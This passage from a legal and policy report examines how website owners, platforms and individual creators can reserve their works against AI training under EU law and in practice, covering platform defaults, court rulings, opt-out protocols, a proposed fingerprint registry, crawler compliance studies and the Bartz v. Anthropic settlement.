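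Cloudflare came close to a more harmful mistake, which could have removed small sites with advertisements from Google's results because their owners had ignored a settings page. In July 2026 Lee and Becker announced that from 15 September the company would block training crawlers by default on pages with advertisements, for all new domains. Search Engine Journal reported that free customers who had never changed their settings would move to the new default too. Cloudflare also planned to apply its strictest matching rule to crawlers with several purposes, such as Googlebot, so a block on training could also have blocked crawling for search. Cloudflare promised to warn customers and let them decline.

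On the day the change was due, Cloudflare announced a way for sites to refuse training while still letting such crawlers in for search (*Have it both ways*, 2026). It had worked out the arrangement with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Southern's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (2026) reported that Google and Apple already respected such a refusal, while Microsoft's Bing did not yet support it in robots.txt.

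Even when owners make a choice, the vendor may add to it. A customer who turns on the managed file asks Cloudflare to refuse training. In July Cloudflare began adding `use=reference` to the files of all customers who had already done so. This signal allows crawlers to index a page, quote a short excerpt and link back, but not to summarise the page or reproduce it in full. Many customers would presumably agree with that, but they had not expressed this preference, which concerns a different use from training.

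Keller (2026), in *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies*, argues that companies like Cloudflare can shape these signals faster than standards bodies or individual publishers can. He has a stake because he edits the IETF's competing vocabulary, but the Czech figures support his argument. Shoptet changed the national refusal rate in about a month, while the IETF group has spent nearly two years on definitions. Another risk of relying on a vendor is that it may close. Keller reports that Spawning AI apparently stopped operating in the summer of 2025, which ended both its ai.txt file and its registry of works.

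### Three ways to design the setting

Lawenda compares three designs. A platform can refuse AI training on its customers' behalf, tell them so and explain how to change the setting. It can ask each customer at sign-up. Or it can have no default and wait for customers to find the setting.

A default with disclosure reaches the most sites, but disclosure on a help page informs only the people who read it. Lawenda could not tell from the files whether Shoptet's customers know what their shops declare, and he suggests surveying them.

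Asking website owners at sign-up gives much better evidence of what they want. Cloudflare, Lawenda's example, adopted this approach in July 2025. But people who already have a site never see the question, and the way a platform asks it affects the answer. Lawenda cites studies of cookie notices, which found that preselected answers, and even the notice's position on the page, change what people choose.

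According to Lawenda, the third design respects the owner's autonomy most, but this is true only for owners who know about the setting. Under an opt-out law, a site without a signal can be used for training, so having no default has the same practical effect as a default that allows training.

A platform could combine the first two designs by refusing at first and asking the owner a few weeks later, when the shop is running and the owner can make sense of the question. This would protect people who never answer and record a real decision from those who do. Either step would help the illustrator who posts on other people's platforms. The combination would make little difference to the newspaper group, which writes its own file.

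### Does a default count in law?

Article 4(3) of the EU directive applies to works whose use has been "expressly reserved by their rightholders". It is an open question whether a platform's default setting meets that condition.

A shopkeeper can argue that the refusal is hers because she accepted the platform's terms, published her shop with the setting in place and could have changed it at any time. An AI developer can answer that overlooking a setting is not an express reservation of rights. The developer can also argue that the shopkeeper may not hold the rights, since the photographs and descriptions in a small shop often come from the manufacturer. Keller makes the same point about site owners generally.

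A German appeal court accepted that an image agency's reservation counted as the photographer's because the agency held a licence from him. A shop platform has a much looser connection with the pictures in its customers' shops. Vendors have tried to help with the wording of reservations. The file described in Cloudflare's *robots.txt setting*, for example, declares every restriction an express reservation of rights under Article 4. This makes the meaning of the signal clear, but it doesn't make whoever switched it on the owner of the works.

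If courts decide that default settings don't count, between 15% and 78% of the refusals on Lawenda's lists could lose their legal force, depending on the country. A cautious developer has little reason to wait for a ruling, because refusing sites are a small part of the web and leaving them all out takes less work than investigating who chose each setting.

### When the platform sells the posts

A social network's terms of service usually give it a licence to whatever users post, so it can do more than set an opt-out signal. Some companies use that licence to train their own models, as Meta does with public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Others sell AI developers access to the posts.

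Reddit, a network of discussion forums, has had such a deal with Google since 2024, worth roughly $60 million a year according to the investor site Insider Monkey's *Reddit (RDDT) May Walk Away From Google’s (GOOGL) $60 Million-a-Year Deal*. Reddit did not ask its users about the deal individually. Everyone who opens an account accepts its user agreement. Users keep the copyright in their posts but grant Reddit a licence that it can pass on to other companies. The licence is royalty-free, so Reddit owes them no share of Google's money.

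Reddit has about 130 million daily users, according to *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (The Straits Times, 2026), so an equal split of the licensing income would give each of them less than 50 cents a year. Few people would negotiate over that amount, even if Reddit offered. The total is worth having only because Reddit can sell all the posts together.

Investors also influence what Reddit does with the posts its users wrote. Its shares fell 21% when it reported results for the second quarter of 2026 without any new licensing deals, although sales had grown by 61%. Reddit then began to close free access to posts. MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026) reports that Reddit will keep its existing agreements but end access by March 2027 to its older public data interface, which outside programs use to download posts. *Reddit, AI, and the Era of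 Data Silos* (ykevinzhang, 2026) describes how Reddit is also restricting posts to logged-in users, and connects this with Google's AI answers, which send fewer readers to the site.

Reddit users who object to the Google deal can stop posting or delete old posts, but deletion does not remove those posts from a model Google has already trained. Nor can someone who wrote advice on Reddit because anyone could read it keep that advice open. Reddit has made both decisions for its users, and unlike the Shoptet customer, they have no setting to change.

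### Bluesky's proposal

In early 2025, Bluesky, a smaller social network, published a proposal to let users declare whether outsiders could collect their posts for AI training. The preference would have been attached to a person's account instead of a web domain, which would have suited the illustrator.

Many users reacted angrily to the proposal because they thought it would let Bluesky itself train AI on their posts, according to Knodel and Hingle (2025) in *The Ghibli-Style AI Trend Shows Why Creators Need Their Own Consent Tools*. Its purpose was to give users a say over other companies' use of their posts. Knodel and Hingle blame the confusion on people's lack of experience in expressing such preferences online. Users' suspicion was also understandable because they had watched other networks change their terms to permit training. By April 2025, the proposal had led to no change on the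 platform.

The preference would have had limits even if users had welcomed it. Outside companies could have ignored it, as they can ignore robots.txt. It would not have covered copies of the illustrator's drawings that other people posted from their own accounts. Bluesky would still have needed a rule for posts by users who never opened the setting.

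## Who can make a valid reservation under EU law?

In the European Union, Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive obliges developers to follow a line in robots.txt that would otherwise be only a request. Once a rights holder has made a valid reservation, the exception for text and data mining no longer applies. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* confirms that a developer must then get authorisation to use the work.

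On paper, the opt-out lets every rights holder refuse the use of their work for AI training. Whether an illustrator or a community archive can use it depends on who may make a reservation and in what form. European courts disagree about the form.

### The conditions in Article 4(3)

For works that are publicly available online, the rights holder must reserve the use expressly and "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". The words "such as" suggest that other forms might also be acceptable. Lawenda compared five countries and found that some legislatures were stricter when they wrote the rule into national law.

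| Country | What a reservation needs for works online |
|---|---|
| Germany | Machine-readable form; anything else has no effect |
| Poland | A machine-readable format, together with metadata |
| Czech Republic | Express wording, by machine-readable means |
| Hungary | An objection in advance, in machine-readable form |
| Slovakia | Express wording, in no particular form |

A developer could copy the same picture in any of these countries, so a cautious rights holder has to meet the requirements of the strictest national law, which is probably Poland's. National courts should interpret their own law in line with the directive. This may narrow the differences, but a freelance illustrator can hardly be expected to predict how.

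Rights holders cannot opt out of mining for scientific research, which has a separate exception in Article 3 of the directive. Contracts cannot override that exception. The directive does not protect the Article 4 exception from contracts in the same way, so a website's terms of use may also be able to rule out commercial mining.

Article 4 also applies only to works that the developer can access lawfully. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Advocate General Szpunar, in his November opinion, interprets this condition to mean that developers may not collect works from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites or get around technical protection. A publisher with a paywall therefore has some protection even without a reservation, unlike someone who posts drawings where everybody can see them.

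### What developers have to do

Article 4 makes copying unlawful after a valid reservation, but it doesn't require developers to look for reservations. That duty comes from Article 53(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act, which requires companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market to have a policy for complying with copyright law. The policy must cover how they identify and comply with reservations, using state-of-the-art technology.

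The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, turns this duty into more specific commitments. Signing it is voluntary. Measure 1.3 covers reservations.

| Rule | Who must follow it | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4(3) of the copyright directive | Anyone who copies works for text and data mining outside the research exception | Get permission if the rights holder has made a valid reservation |
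| Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Adopt a copyright policy; find valid reservations and comply with them |
| Measure 1.3 of the Code of Practice | Providers that have signed the Code | Use crawlers that obey robots.txt; comply with other suitable machine-readable protocols |

The commitment on robots.txt also covers later versions of the protocol if the IETF shows that developers and rights holders can use them in practice. The "other protocols" are those that a European or international standards body has adopted, or that interested parties agreed on in a process run by the Commission.

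A company can follow the Code and still break copyright law, because the Code does not replace the directive. According to Lawenda, the Code also does not affect reservations that rights holders make by other appropriate means. But the duty in the AI Act refers back to Article 4(3), so neither the Act nor the Code can make an invalid reservation valid.

### A ban written for people

In the leading case on validity, the stock photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION over one photograph. LAION is a non-profit association that publishes a free dataset of more than 5.85 billion image-text pairs for training AI models. According to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, LAION had downloaded his picture from the website of a stock photo agency that prohibited automated downloading. It made the copy in the second half of 2021 to check, using an existing model, whether the picture matched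 its description.

The agency told visitors in English not to use automated programs, applets or bots, under the heading "Restrictions" on a subpage of its site, as Kluwer Copyright Blog's *German Regional Court (Landgericht) of Hamburg paves the way* (2024) reports. Anybody who read the page would have understood the ban, but LAION's software did not read the page.

In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION under the research exception. The judges remarked, without having to decide the point, that the ban might well count as machine-readable because AI systems can now interpret ordinary language.

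Kneschke appealed, and on 10 December 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed the appeal on two grounds, either of which would have been enough. It agreed that the research exception covered LAION. It also held that Article 4 covered the copying, because the agency's ban was not machine-readable.

Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* explains the test that the appeal judges used. Software must be able to capture the text of a reservation and interpret it well enough for an automated process to leave out the reserved works. The judges took this test from the German legislature's explanation of its law, which was meant to let data mining run automatically while still giving rights holders a veto.

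The ban failed this test partly because the judges considered what software could do in the second half of 2021, before large language models were widely available. According to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*, Kneschke had not proved that tools for reliably interpreting such bans were widely available at that time. The agency's ban also did not mention text and data mining, so software would have had to work out whether a general ban on bots covered it.

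heise online's *AI Training* reports that anyone who uses a work under the exception must prove that they met its conditions, while the rights holder is responsible for making the reservation machine-readable. An individual photographer who states the reservation in a plain sentence may therefore need evidence of what language technology could do on the day the work was copied, and may not know when that was.

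The judges left open whether a ban written as a plain sentence would be valid today. Their test depends on the technology available at the time of use, so the same wording could have no effect in 2021 but be valid in 2026. Wolters Kluwer doubts that a court would reach the same result on identical facts from 2025. The judges also did not rule on companies training models, because LAION had only used the photograph to check its description.

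The case helped rights holders like Kneschke on one point, because the judges accepted his licensee's reservation as his own. A rights holder can therefore leave the technical work to a business partner, provided the two have a contract and the partner does the work properly.

Kneschke took the case to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. The court scheduled a hearing for 3 September 2026, according to *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) by CEPIC, which represents picture agencies. The ruling is due on 17 December (Zeitgeistish, *Fotos für KI-Training*, 2026). It may not settle what form a reservation must take, because the judges could find for LAION on the research exception alone.

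### What other courts have accepted

Before the Hamburg appeal, two courts had examined in detail how a rights holder must express a reservation. In October 2024 the Amsterdam District Court held that automated systems must be able to detect a reservation and act on it in practice. The publisher DPG Media had sued HowardsHome, a news monitoring service, and relied on a robots.txt file that excluded only certain AI crawlers. According to Lawenda, the court found this insufficient. The ruling weakens the position of the many newspapers that block crawlers one by one, because a company whose crawler isn't on the list can argue that the newspaper never reserved its rights against it.

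The Danish Maritime and Commercial Court was much more generous in October 2025, holding that a ban on scraping or data mining in a publicly accessible policy page could be an appropriate reservation. Under that approach, the agency's subpage might have been enough for Kneschke. Lawenda also cites a Hungarian dispute over search indexing, in which appeal judges in Budapest accepted robots.txt as a machine-readable way to object. None of these three cases concerned AI training.

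In November 2025, a Munich court ruled on training in a case that GEMA, the German collective management organisation for music, brought against OpenAI over song lyrics. According to the summary published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's database of laws and judgments, the text and data mining exception covers copies made to assemble the training data. It does not cover the copying involved in training the model, which the court found had memorised the lyrics. If higher courts adopted this view, a songwriter whose lyrics a model had memorised could object to that copying without having reserved their rights.

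Unlike the Munich judges, Szpunar thinks the exception generally covers training. Cornelißen reports that he accepts robots.txt as a common way to reserve rights, expressly including Google's own rule, Google-Extended. He would also accept terms of use if today's crawlers can reliably interpret them. This is close to the Hamburg test, except that he applies it to current technology.

He treats silence differently when a chatbot retrieves news articles to answer a question. He rejected Google's argument that publishers implicitly allow this by leaving their articles open to bots. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) reports that one reason was that Google uses the same bots for search, so a publisher that blocks them may lose visibility there. A publisher may therefore leave a bot unblocked only because it needs readers. The same could be true of many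 sites that have not objected to training, although Google-Extended lets them refuse training without leaving the search results.

The Court of Justice has not yet set a date for its judgment. Szpunar advised the judges to declare the training questions inadmissible, so the judgment may not address reservations.

### Is a plain sentence enough?

Who can use this right in practice depends on whether a reservation in ordinary language counts. Mondaq's *AI and the Redefinition of Law in Code* argues that if only machine-readable reservations count, power passes to large publishers and platforms that can encode them. An illustrator, for example, cannot edit a social network's robots.txt file, but she can write "no AI training" under a drawing.

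Developers reasonably reply that they process billions of pages in many languages, and that a ban on "bots" might be about training, search engines or overloaded servers. According to Wolters Kluwer, LAION told the Hamburg court that software must be able to find, understand and classify a restriction without any risk of error. That standard is too high, because software has misread plenty of robots.txt files, which everyone accepts as machine-readable. A fairer test would be whether software makes few enough mistakes, and language models have made that test much easier to meet since 2021.

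Relatively few websites would currently benefit from a more generous rule. Lawenda estimates that between 0.005% and 0.092% of sites, depending on the country, object to mining or training in their terms pages. In Germany, where two thirds of sites link to such a page, counting objections that appear only in terms pages would add about 5% to the number of refusals. But his figures do not include captions and profiles on social networks, where a person without a website could write an objection.

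Mondaq also argues that accepting reservations written only in plain language would be unworkable for developers, and proposes a graduated rule under which rights holders' responsibilities would depend on their capacity. The idea is attractive but hard to automate, because a crawler cannot tell from a picture whether it belongs to a freelancer or a large agency.

### One drawing in four places

Suppose the illustrator draws a fox, posts it on her portfolio site and a social network, and licenses it to a bakery for its website. A fan then crops the drawing and reposts it on a blog. The illustrator has refused AI training in the robots.txt file on her own domain, but no one has refused it on the other three sites.

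| Copy of the fox | Who controls the address | Does a location-based reservation cover it? | Would a work-based reservation cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio site | The illustrator | Yes, through her own file | Yes |
| Bakery's site | The bakery or its web host | Only if the bakery or host refuses | Yes, if the developer checks for it |
| Social network | The platform | Only if the platform refuses | Yes, if the developer checks for it |
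| Fan's blog | The fan or the blog host | Only if the fan or host refuses | Yes, if the developer checks and the cropped copy still matches |

Her reservation covers one of the four copies. She could probably cover the bakery's copy with a contract clause requiring the bakery to refuse training on its site. The bakery is her licensee, so the Hamburg ruling suggests its reservation would count as hers. The social network also has a licence from her, through its terms of service, but she cannot add clauses to those terms.

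The fan has no licence. If the robots.txt file on his blog disallows AI training, a developer that obeys it will leave the fox out, but one that ignores it can argue that no rights holder made the reservation. The community archive has the same problem with letters whose copyright it does not own, unless the donors gave it suitable rights. The newspaper group mostly avoids the problem on its own domains because it usually holds the rights to what it publishes there.

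She could argue that the refusal on her portfolio site covers every copy. This has some basis, since Article 4(3) is about reserving the use of a work, not a web address. But the reservation must also take an appropriate form, and under the Hamburg test software has to be able to act on it. Nothing on the fan's blog leads a crawler to her portfolio. She might instead argue that the repost was never lawfully accessible, since the fan had no permission. But Szpunar's examples are obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites, and an ordinary blog does not look like one.

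### The missing list of protocols

Rights holders could make a valid reservation much more easily if the largest developers had agreed on a list of forms they would recognise. The Commission began work on such a list in December 2025 with a public consultation, supported by the EU's Intellectual Property Office. The Commission wanted protocols that are state of the art, technically implementable and widely adopted in the cultural and creative sectors, according to CEPIC's *European Commission launches consultation on AI Act opt-out protocols* (2025).

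The requirement of wide adoption is hard to meet because rights holders have little reason to adopt a protocol that developers don't read, and developers can cite low adoption as a reason not to read it.

The TDM Reservation Protocol, or TDMRep, shows the problem well. Publishers developed it specifically for Article 4(3), through a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium, a body that develops web standards. The consortium has not adopted it as a standard. A site owner can publish the reservation in a file, in a page's code or in the information that the server sends with each page. At its simplest, it looks like this:

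```
tdm-reservation: 1
```

A value of 1 means that the rights holder reserves text and data mining rights. An optional second entry, `tdm-policy`, links to a file with the conditions for a licence. Because the protocol refers to text and data mining, the category used in the directive, its legal meaning is clearer than that of a ban on GPTBot. Hardly anyone uses it, though. Lawenda found files with such a reservation on 1 to 173 domains per country.

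Another candidate, from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), attaches the reservation to an individual file, such as a photograph. It builds on C2PA, a technical specification for recording a file's origin and edits. The reservation would stay attached to the illustrator's fox at the bakery and on the social network, as long as nobody removed the metadata.

The technology industry opposes both. *Copyright & AI* sets out the industry's case on the Disruptive Competition Project, a policy site run by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade body. The article objects that TDMRep gives site owners no more control over locations than robots.txt does, and that the two can conflict. For example, a site might reserve all mining through TDMRep but admit GPTBot in robots.txt. The article also objects that TDMRep's policy files contain legal terms that crawlers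 cannot turn into instructions at the scale of the web.

The article's criticism of CAWG is stronger. A record of which camera took a picture does not establish who owns the copyright, and ownership can change after the file has spread. Adding identities to provenance records could also endanger journalists, whistleblowers and dissidents, which is why the designers of C2PA left identity out.

The trade body wants the Commission to support the IETF's work on robots.txt instead of requiring either protocol. One worldwide standard would be cheaper for developers to follow, and rights holders would have only one system to learn. It would also keep Europe from adopting signals that nobody reads elsewhere. Wolters Kluwer argues that different protocols can coexist only if they share a vocabulary, so that "training" means the same thing in each.

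But the IETF's working group has been stuck on that vocabulary for a long time, and the delay hurts rights holders more than developers, who may use any work that lacks a valid reservation until a standard arrives. Even a better robots.txt would still be a location-based opt-out, so other people would control the opt-out for three of the four foxes.

The Commission held a workshop on the protocols on 2 June 2026 and published a summary report soon afterwards, according to CEPIC's *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026). It had planned to reach agreement after two workshops. The Disruptive Competition Project reports that participants disagreed so widely at the first that the Commission delayed the second. It also reports that the Commission had excluded the industry's trade associations from the workshops. Lawenda found that no list had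 appeared by October. Robots.txt is the only protocol named in Measure 1.3, and the token announced in October still relies on it.

### A registry of fingerprints

The Commission has also studied a work-based alternative, a registry where rights holders would record their reservations. Developers would check each work against the registry, regardless of where they found the copy. The study, published in July 2026, found the idea feasible.

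The system would rely on the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), an open standard since 2024. Software computes the code from the file itself, so there is no label for a website to strip. Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry* describes the code as having several layers. One layer changes if a single byte of the file changes, which helps confirm that two files are identical. Another represents the content and stays similar when somebody compresses a picture, converts it to another format or crops it slightly.

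The illustrator's software would compute a code for the fox, create a record in the registry and add her refusal. A developer that had collected the fan's copy would compute a code for that file, look for a match in the registry and remove the picture if it found one. If she later changed her mind, she could edit the record, and the change would apply to every copy that a developer checked afterwards.

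The developer must obtain the file before it can compute the code, so the registry would keep the fox picture out of training but would not stop crawlers from collecting it. The study describes a separate list of whole websites to exclude, for owners who want to stop the crawling as well. Somebody must also decide how similar two codes have to be to count as a match. A strict threshold would miss heavily cropped copies, while a loose one could remove pictures by other people who never objected.

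Preiss (2026), in *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs*, reports that the study proposes a pilot of the registry before any wider launch. The pilot would test a central search tool connected to industry or national bodies, which would handle the registrations. This arrangement suits sectors that already keep good catalogues. A music organisation, for example, could register its members' recordings in bulk, using identifiers it already has.

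The illustrator may not belong to any such body. According to the study, registration should be open to everyone, including individuals who fill in a form by hand, and existing software can compute the codes in a web browser without uploading the files. She could therefore register, but she would have to hear about the registry and enter her drawings herself. An organisation for visual artists could register its members' works if it had their files and permission, but for non-members the study mainly proposes the form.

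The registry also wouldn't settle who owns a work, as Pinsent Masons notes. Someone could register drawings that belong to someone else. The study describes procedures for such disputes, which might help the illustrator if a stranger claimed her fox. The archive, however, may not know who could properly register a letter from an unknown writer.

STM's *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry* gives the view of academic publishers, who are unenthusiastic about the registry even though they are well placed to use it. STM, their trade association, objects that the registry would be expensive to build and maintain and would not resolve doubts about whether AI companies comply. The second objection is more serious, because a registry is useful only if developers consult it, and no rule currently requires them to consult this one. The Commission could change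 that by adding the registry to the list of agreed protocols, at least for companies that have signed the Code.

AI developers consulted for the study said that checks would have to be automatic and fast, without adding excessive costs to large training pipelines. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, also limits how far the EU can push registration, because it prevents countries from making the enjoyment of copyright depend on formalities. The European Commission therefore describes the registry as an additional way to make a reservation, and rights holders could go on using the others. The illustrator would lose nothing by staying out, but developers would still have to read the other signals.

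The Commission has not yet decided whether to run the pilot. It is also reviewing the 2019 directive, including the mining exceptions, after the European Parliament called the existing framework insufficient in March 2026.

### When the page contains personal data

Data protection law offers some people another route because it protects the person the information is about, whoever owns the copyright. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted draft guidelines on web scraping for generative AI. According to *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026), the board recommends that developers avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt, ai.txt or CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs.

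The draft also applies when a developer buys or reuses a dataset that another organisation has scraped. If a developer hires somebody to scrape the data, the developer is typically responsible as the controller, the party that decides why and how to process it.

A site's refusal would therefore count under data protection law even where it fails as a copyright reservation. The fan with the blog does not own the copyright in the fox, but a block on his site would still give developers a reason to avoid the personal data there. Zyte, which sells scraping services, objects in *Why Europe's new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* that the draft would give technical signals legal weight in deciding whether collecting personal data is lawful.

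The recommendation would help the illustrator where her name, photograph or biography appears on a site that blocks scraping. It would not help her on a platform that allows crawlers. A drawing of a fox contains no personal data by itself. Public comments on the draft closed on 30 October, and the board may still change it.

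## What does it take to enforce a refusal?

A refusal that meets every legal condition can still fail in practice. Crawlers have to read it and comply, which requires control over a server. It also has to reach copies of the work on other sites and in old datasets, which requires records that identify the work. If a developer ignores the refusal, somebody needs a means of monitoring to notice the breach and must be able to act on it. Acting usually takes money, and in the United States it may also require a copyright registration from years earlier.

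### Do crawlers obey robots.txt?

Liu and colleagues put up two test websites in September 2024 and logged every visit for six months. The robots.txt file on one site disallowed all crawlers, while the other disallowed AI crawlers by name. Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted, and seven obeyed the files. The seven included the crawlers that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl use to collect training data. ByteDance's crawler read the file and fetched the pages anyway. ChatGPT-User, which normally fetches pages to answer a user's question, visited once without reading the file.

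The researchers tested these assistant crawlers by asking chatbots to open the test sites. ChatGPT's and Meta's own crawlers obeyed. But ChatGPT's store also offered other companies' apps, and many of these apps used their own crawlers to fetch pages. Of 23 such crawlers, only one properly read and obeyed the robots.txt file, and 20 never requested it. The file therefore worked fairly well against the large firms' training crawlers but hardly at all against these smaller tools, though nine visitors to two obscure sites are a small sample.

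Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) studied much more traffic in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*. They collected 3.9 million requests to 36 of their university's websites over 40 days in early 2025, and identified 130 bots by name. On one busy site they replaced the robots.txt file every two weeks with a stricter version, and compliance fell each time. Crawlers that collect AI training data complied less than those of search-optimisation firms but more than those of ordinary search engines. AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

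The fall in compliance may partly reflect differences in what the rules require. A slow crawler can comply with a request to wait between pages without having read it, but is less likely to stay out of a whole section by chance. Kim and colleagues also found that some of the offending traffic came from impostors using the names of well-behaved crawlers, so counting violations by crawler name attributes some of them to the wrong companies.

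The most recent industry figures come from TollBit, which sells bot monitoring and content licensing to publishers and so benefits when they lose trust in robots.txt. PPC Land (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, about 15% of the AI page fetchers TollBit identified on European sites reached pages that those sites had disallowed. TollBit counts any request for a disallowed page as a bypass, regardless of what the crawler's operator has promised.

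That rule matters because some companies say they may not comply. OpenAI says in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply to ChatGPT-User, because a person starts each request. It removed its commitment to comply in December 2025, a year after Liu and colleagues found that the crawler complied. Perplexity takes the same view of its page fetcher, while Anthropic says that all three of its bots follow robots.txt. TollBit's 15% therefore includes non-compliance both by companies that had promised to comply and by companies that had not, and it does not cover training crawlers.

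Crawling on behalf of users grew more than fifteenfold during 2025, according to network data cited in *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how online shops deal with AI agents. Rights holders can still expect most large developers' crawlers to respect robots.txt when collecting training data, but they can't rely on the file to keep their work out of chatbots' answers.

### Blocking crawlers at the server

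A site owner who does not trust crawlers to obey a refusal can block them at the network level. The server recognises a crawler by its name, network address or behaviour, and returns an error or a test instead of the page. Many owners leave this to a company such as Cloudflare, which handles traffic between the website and its visitors.

Liu and colleagues found that at least 14% of the 10,000 most popular sites were blocking two of Anthropic's crawlers this way in October 2024. Only 35 of those 1,433 sites also named the crawlers in robots.txt. Surveys of robots.txt files therefore miss many refusals by popular sites.

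Basic blocking can be free. Cloudflare offered a one-click switch on its free plan, although only 5.7% of the popular sites that used Cloudflare had turned it on. Someone who runs their own server can write the rules without Cloudflare, but has to keep up with new crawlers. More detailed tools cost money. PPC Land reports that BotBase, Cloudflare's searchable database of known bots, is available only to customers of its enterprise bot management service.

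Lack of control over the website is the bigger obstacle. The community archive's volunteers could turn on the free switch once somebody had told them about it and helped them connect their domain, but the illustrator can't block anything on the social network where she posts.

Even customers who turn on Cloudflare's AI blocking may not know which crawlers it blocks. Cloudflare did not publish the list when Liu and colleagues tested the setting, so they sent requests under roughly 600 crawler names and found that it blocked 17 AI crawlers.

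Blocking also works badly against crawlers that serve several purposes. These crawlers make more than a third of classified crawler requests, according to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a new consent and payment protocol. A site that blocks Googlebot disappears from Google Search, so an owner who wants to refuse only training has to rely on the Google-Extended rule.

Publishers that refuse AI crawlers can also lose readers. PPC Land describes research from Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School in which news publishers that disallowed AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. The researchers saw the drop in data on human browsing, so fewer bot visits don't fully explain it. A newspaper group can measure such a loss and consider whether a licence would make up for it, but a small archive would probably never link a fall in traffic to its refusal.

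### Copies that a new refusal does not reach

Blocking protects one site from the day it starts. By then, earlier copies may be in several datasets.

*How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) checked the robots.txt files of the sites that supplied an existing dataset of captioned images. In a sample of 11.6 million items from the 50 largest sources, about 47% came from sites whose files now bar GPTBot completely, and 27% from sites that bar Common Crawl's crawler. These figures show how much material can remain in circulation after its host has refused. They are not evidence that anybody broke a rule, because many of the refusals probably came after the copying.

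Site owners can use robots.txt to keep pages out of Common Crawl's future archives, but getting pages removed from old archives is much harder. In November 2025, Alex Reisner reported in *The Atlantic* that Common Crawl had told publishers it was removing their articles, but he found no sign that it had modified the content files since 2016. Common Crawl's executive director told him the file format was meant to be immutable.

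Developers can also buy data from companies that collected it earlier or from a different site. If such a dataset included the fan's copy of the fox, the illustrator could ask for its removal only if she knew the dataset existed and could identify her drawing in it, perhaps under someone else's file name. Records would help her do this, but few individuals keep track of everywhere their work has appeared.

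European law doesn't clearly require developers to delete copies they made before a rights holder reserved their rights. Article 4 of the copyright directive lets developers keep copies for as long as text and data mining requires, so a developer can argue that a later reservation doesn't oblige it to delete what it had already lawfully copied.

### What a single author can find out

Site owners can tell from server logs which crawlers visited, provided the crawlers used their own names, but not what happened to the pages afterwards. OpenAI says it may use one crawl for both search and training if a site allows both, according to PPC Land. Liu and colleagues observed Meta using the same crawler names to collect training data and to answer users' requests. Many rights holders never see any logs because they post on platforms.

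A site owner can try to detect scraping by adding a canary token to a page, a unique string that should appear nowhere else. If a chatbot later outputs the string, the chatbot's maker probably obtained the page. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) applies this idea to scrapers. The method requires technical skill and control of the page, and a developer could train on the page without the model reproducing the token.

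Disclosure rules require less effort from authors but reveal little about individual works. The EU's AI Act makes providers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training content. Under the Commission's template of July 2025, providers name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, by amount of content. Smaller companies can list 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

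The newspaper group will probably find its domain on such a list. The illustrator may find her social network there, but she would learn only that the developer scraped the platform, not whether it took her drawings. The archive's domain is probably too small to appear even if the developer copied all of it.

Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a summary of their training datasets, including whether the data contains copyrighted material. For a large language model the answer is almost certainly yes, and an author can't learn from it whether a particular book was used.

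### How authors got paid for pirated books

The writers in *Bartz v. Anthropic* learned much more by suing. The case is the best evidence so far of what it takes to get compensation for unauthorised copying, although it did not concern a refusal to allow training.

Three writers, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot. Anthropic had downloaded about 7 million files from Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, two collections of pirated books. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use but acquiring pirated copies was not. A month later he let the three writers represent other copyright owners, but only on the piracy claims.

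To decide who belonged to this group, called the class, the court had to identify the books and their owners. US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) repeats the definition. A book qualified only if:

- Anthropic had downloaded it from one of the two collections;
- it had an ISBN or ASIN, the identification numbers that publishers and Amazon use;
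- somebody had registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication;
- the registration came before Anthropic's download or within three months of publication.

Copyright exists without registration, but American law rewards owners who register early. The Authors Guild's guide for writers, *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, explains that only owners who registered before the infringement or within three months of publication can claim statutory damages. A court can award these damages, usually $750 to $150,000 per work, without proof of financial loss. If the owner registered within five years of publication, the court also presumes that the certificate is correct about facts such as who wrote and owns the work. Without that presumption, the judge in *Bartz* might have needed a separate inquiry into who owned each book.

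Timely registration also gave the class its bargaining power. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* calculates that statutory damages at the maximum rate could have exceeded $70 billion. In August 2025, a few months before the trial was due to start, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion.

### From 7 million files to 482,460 works

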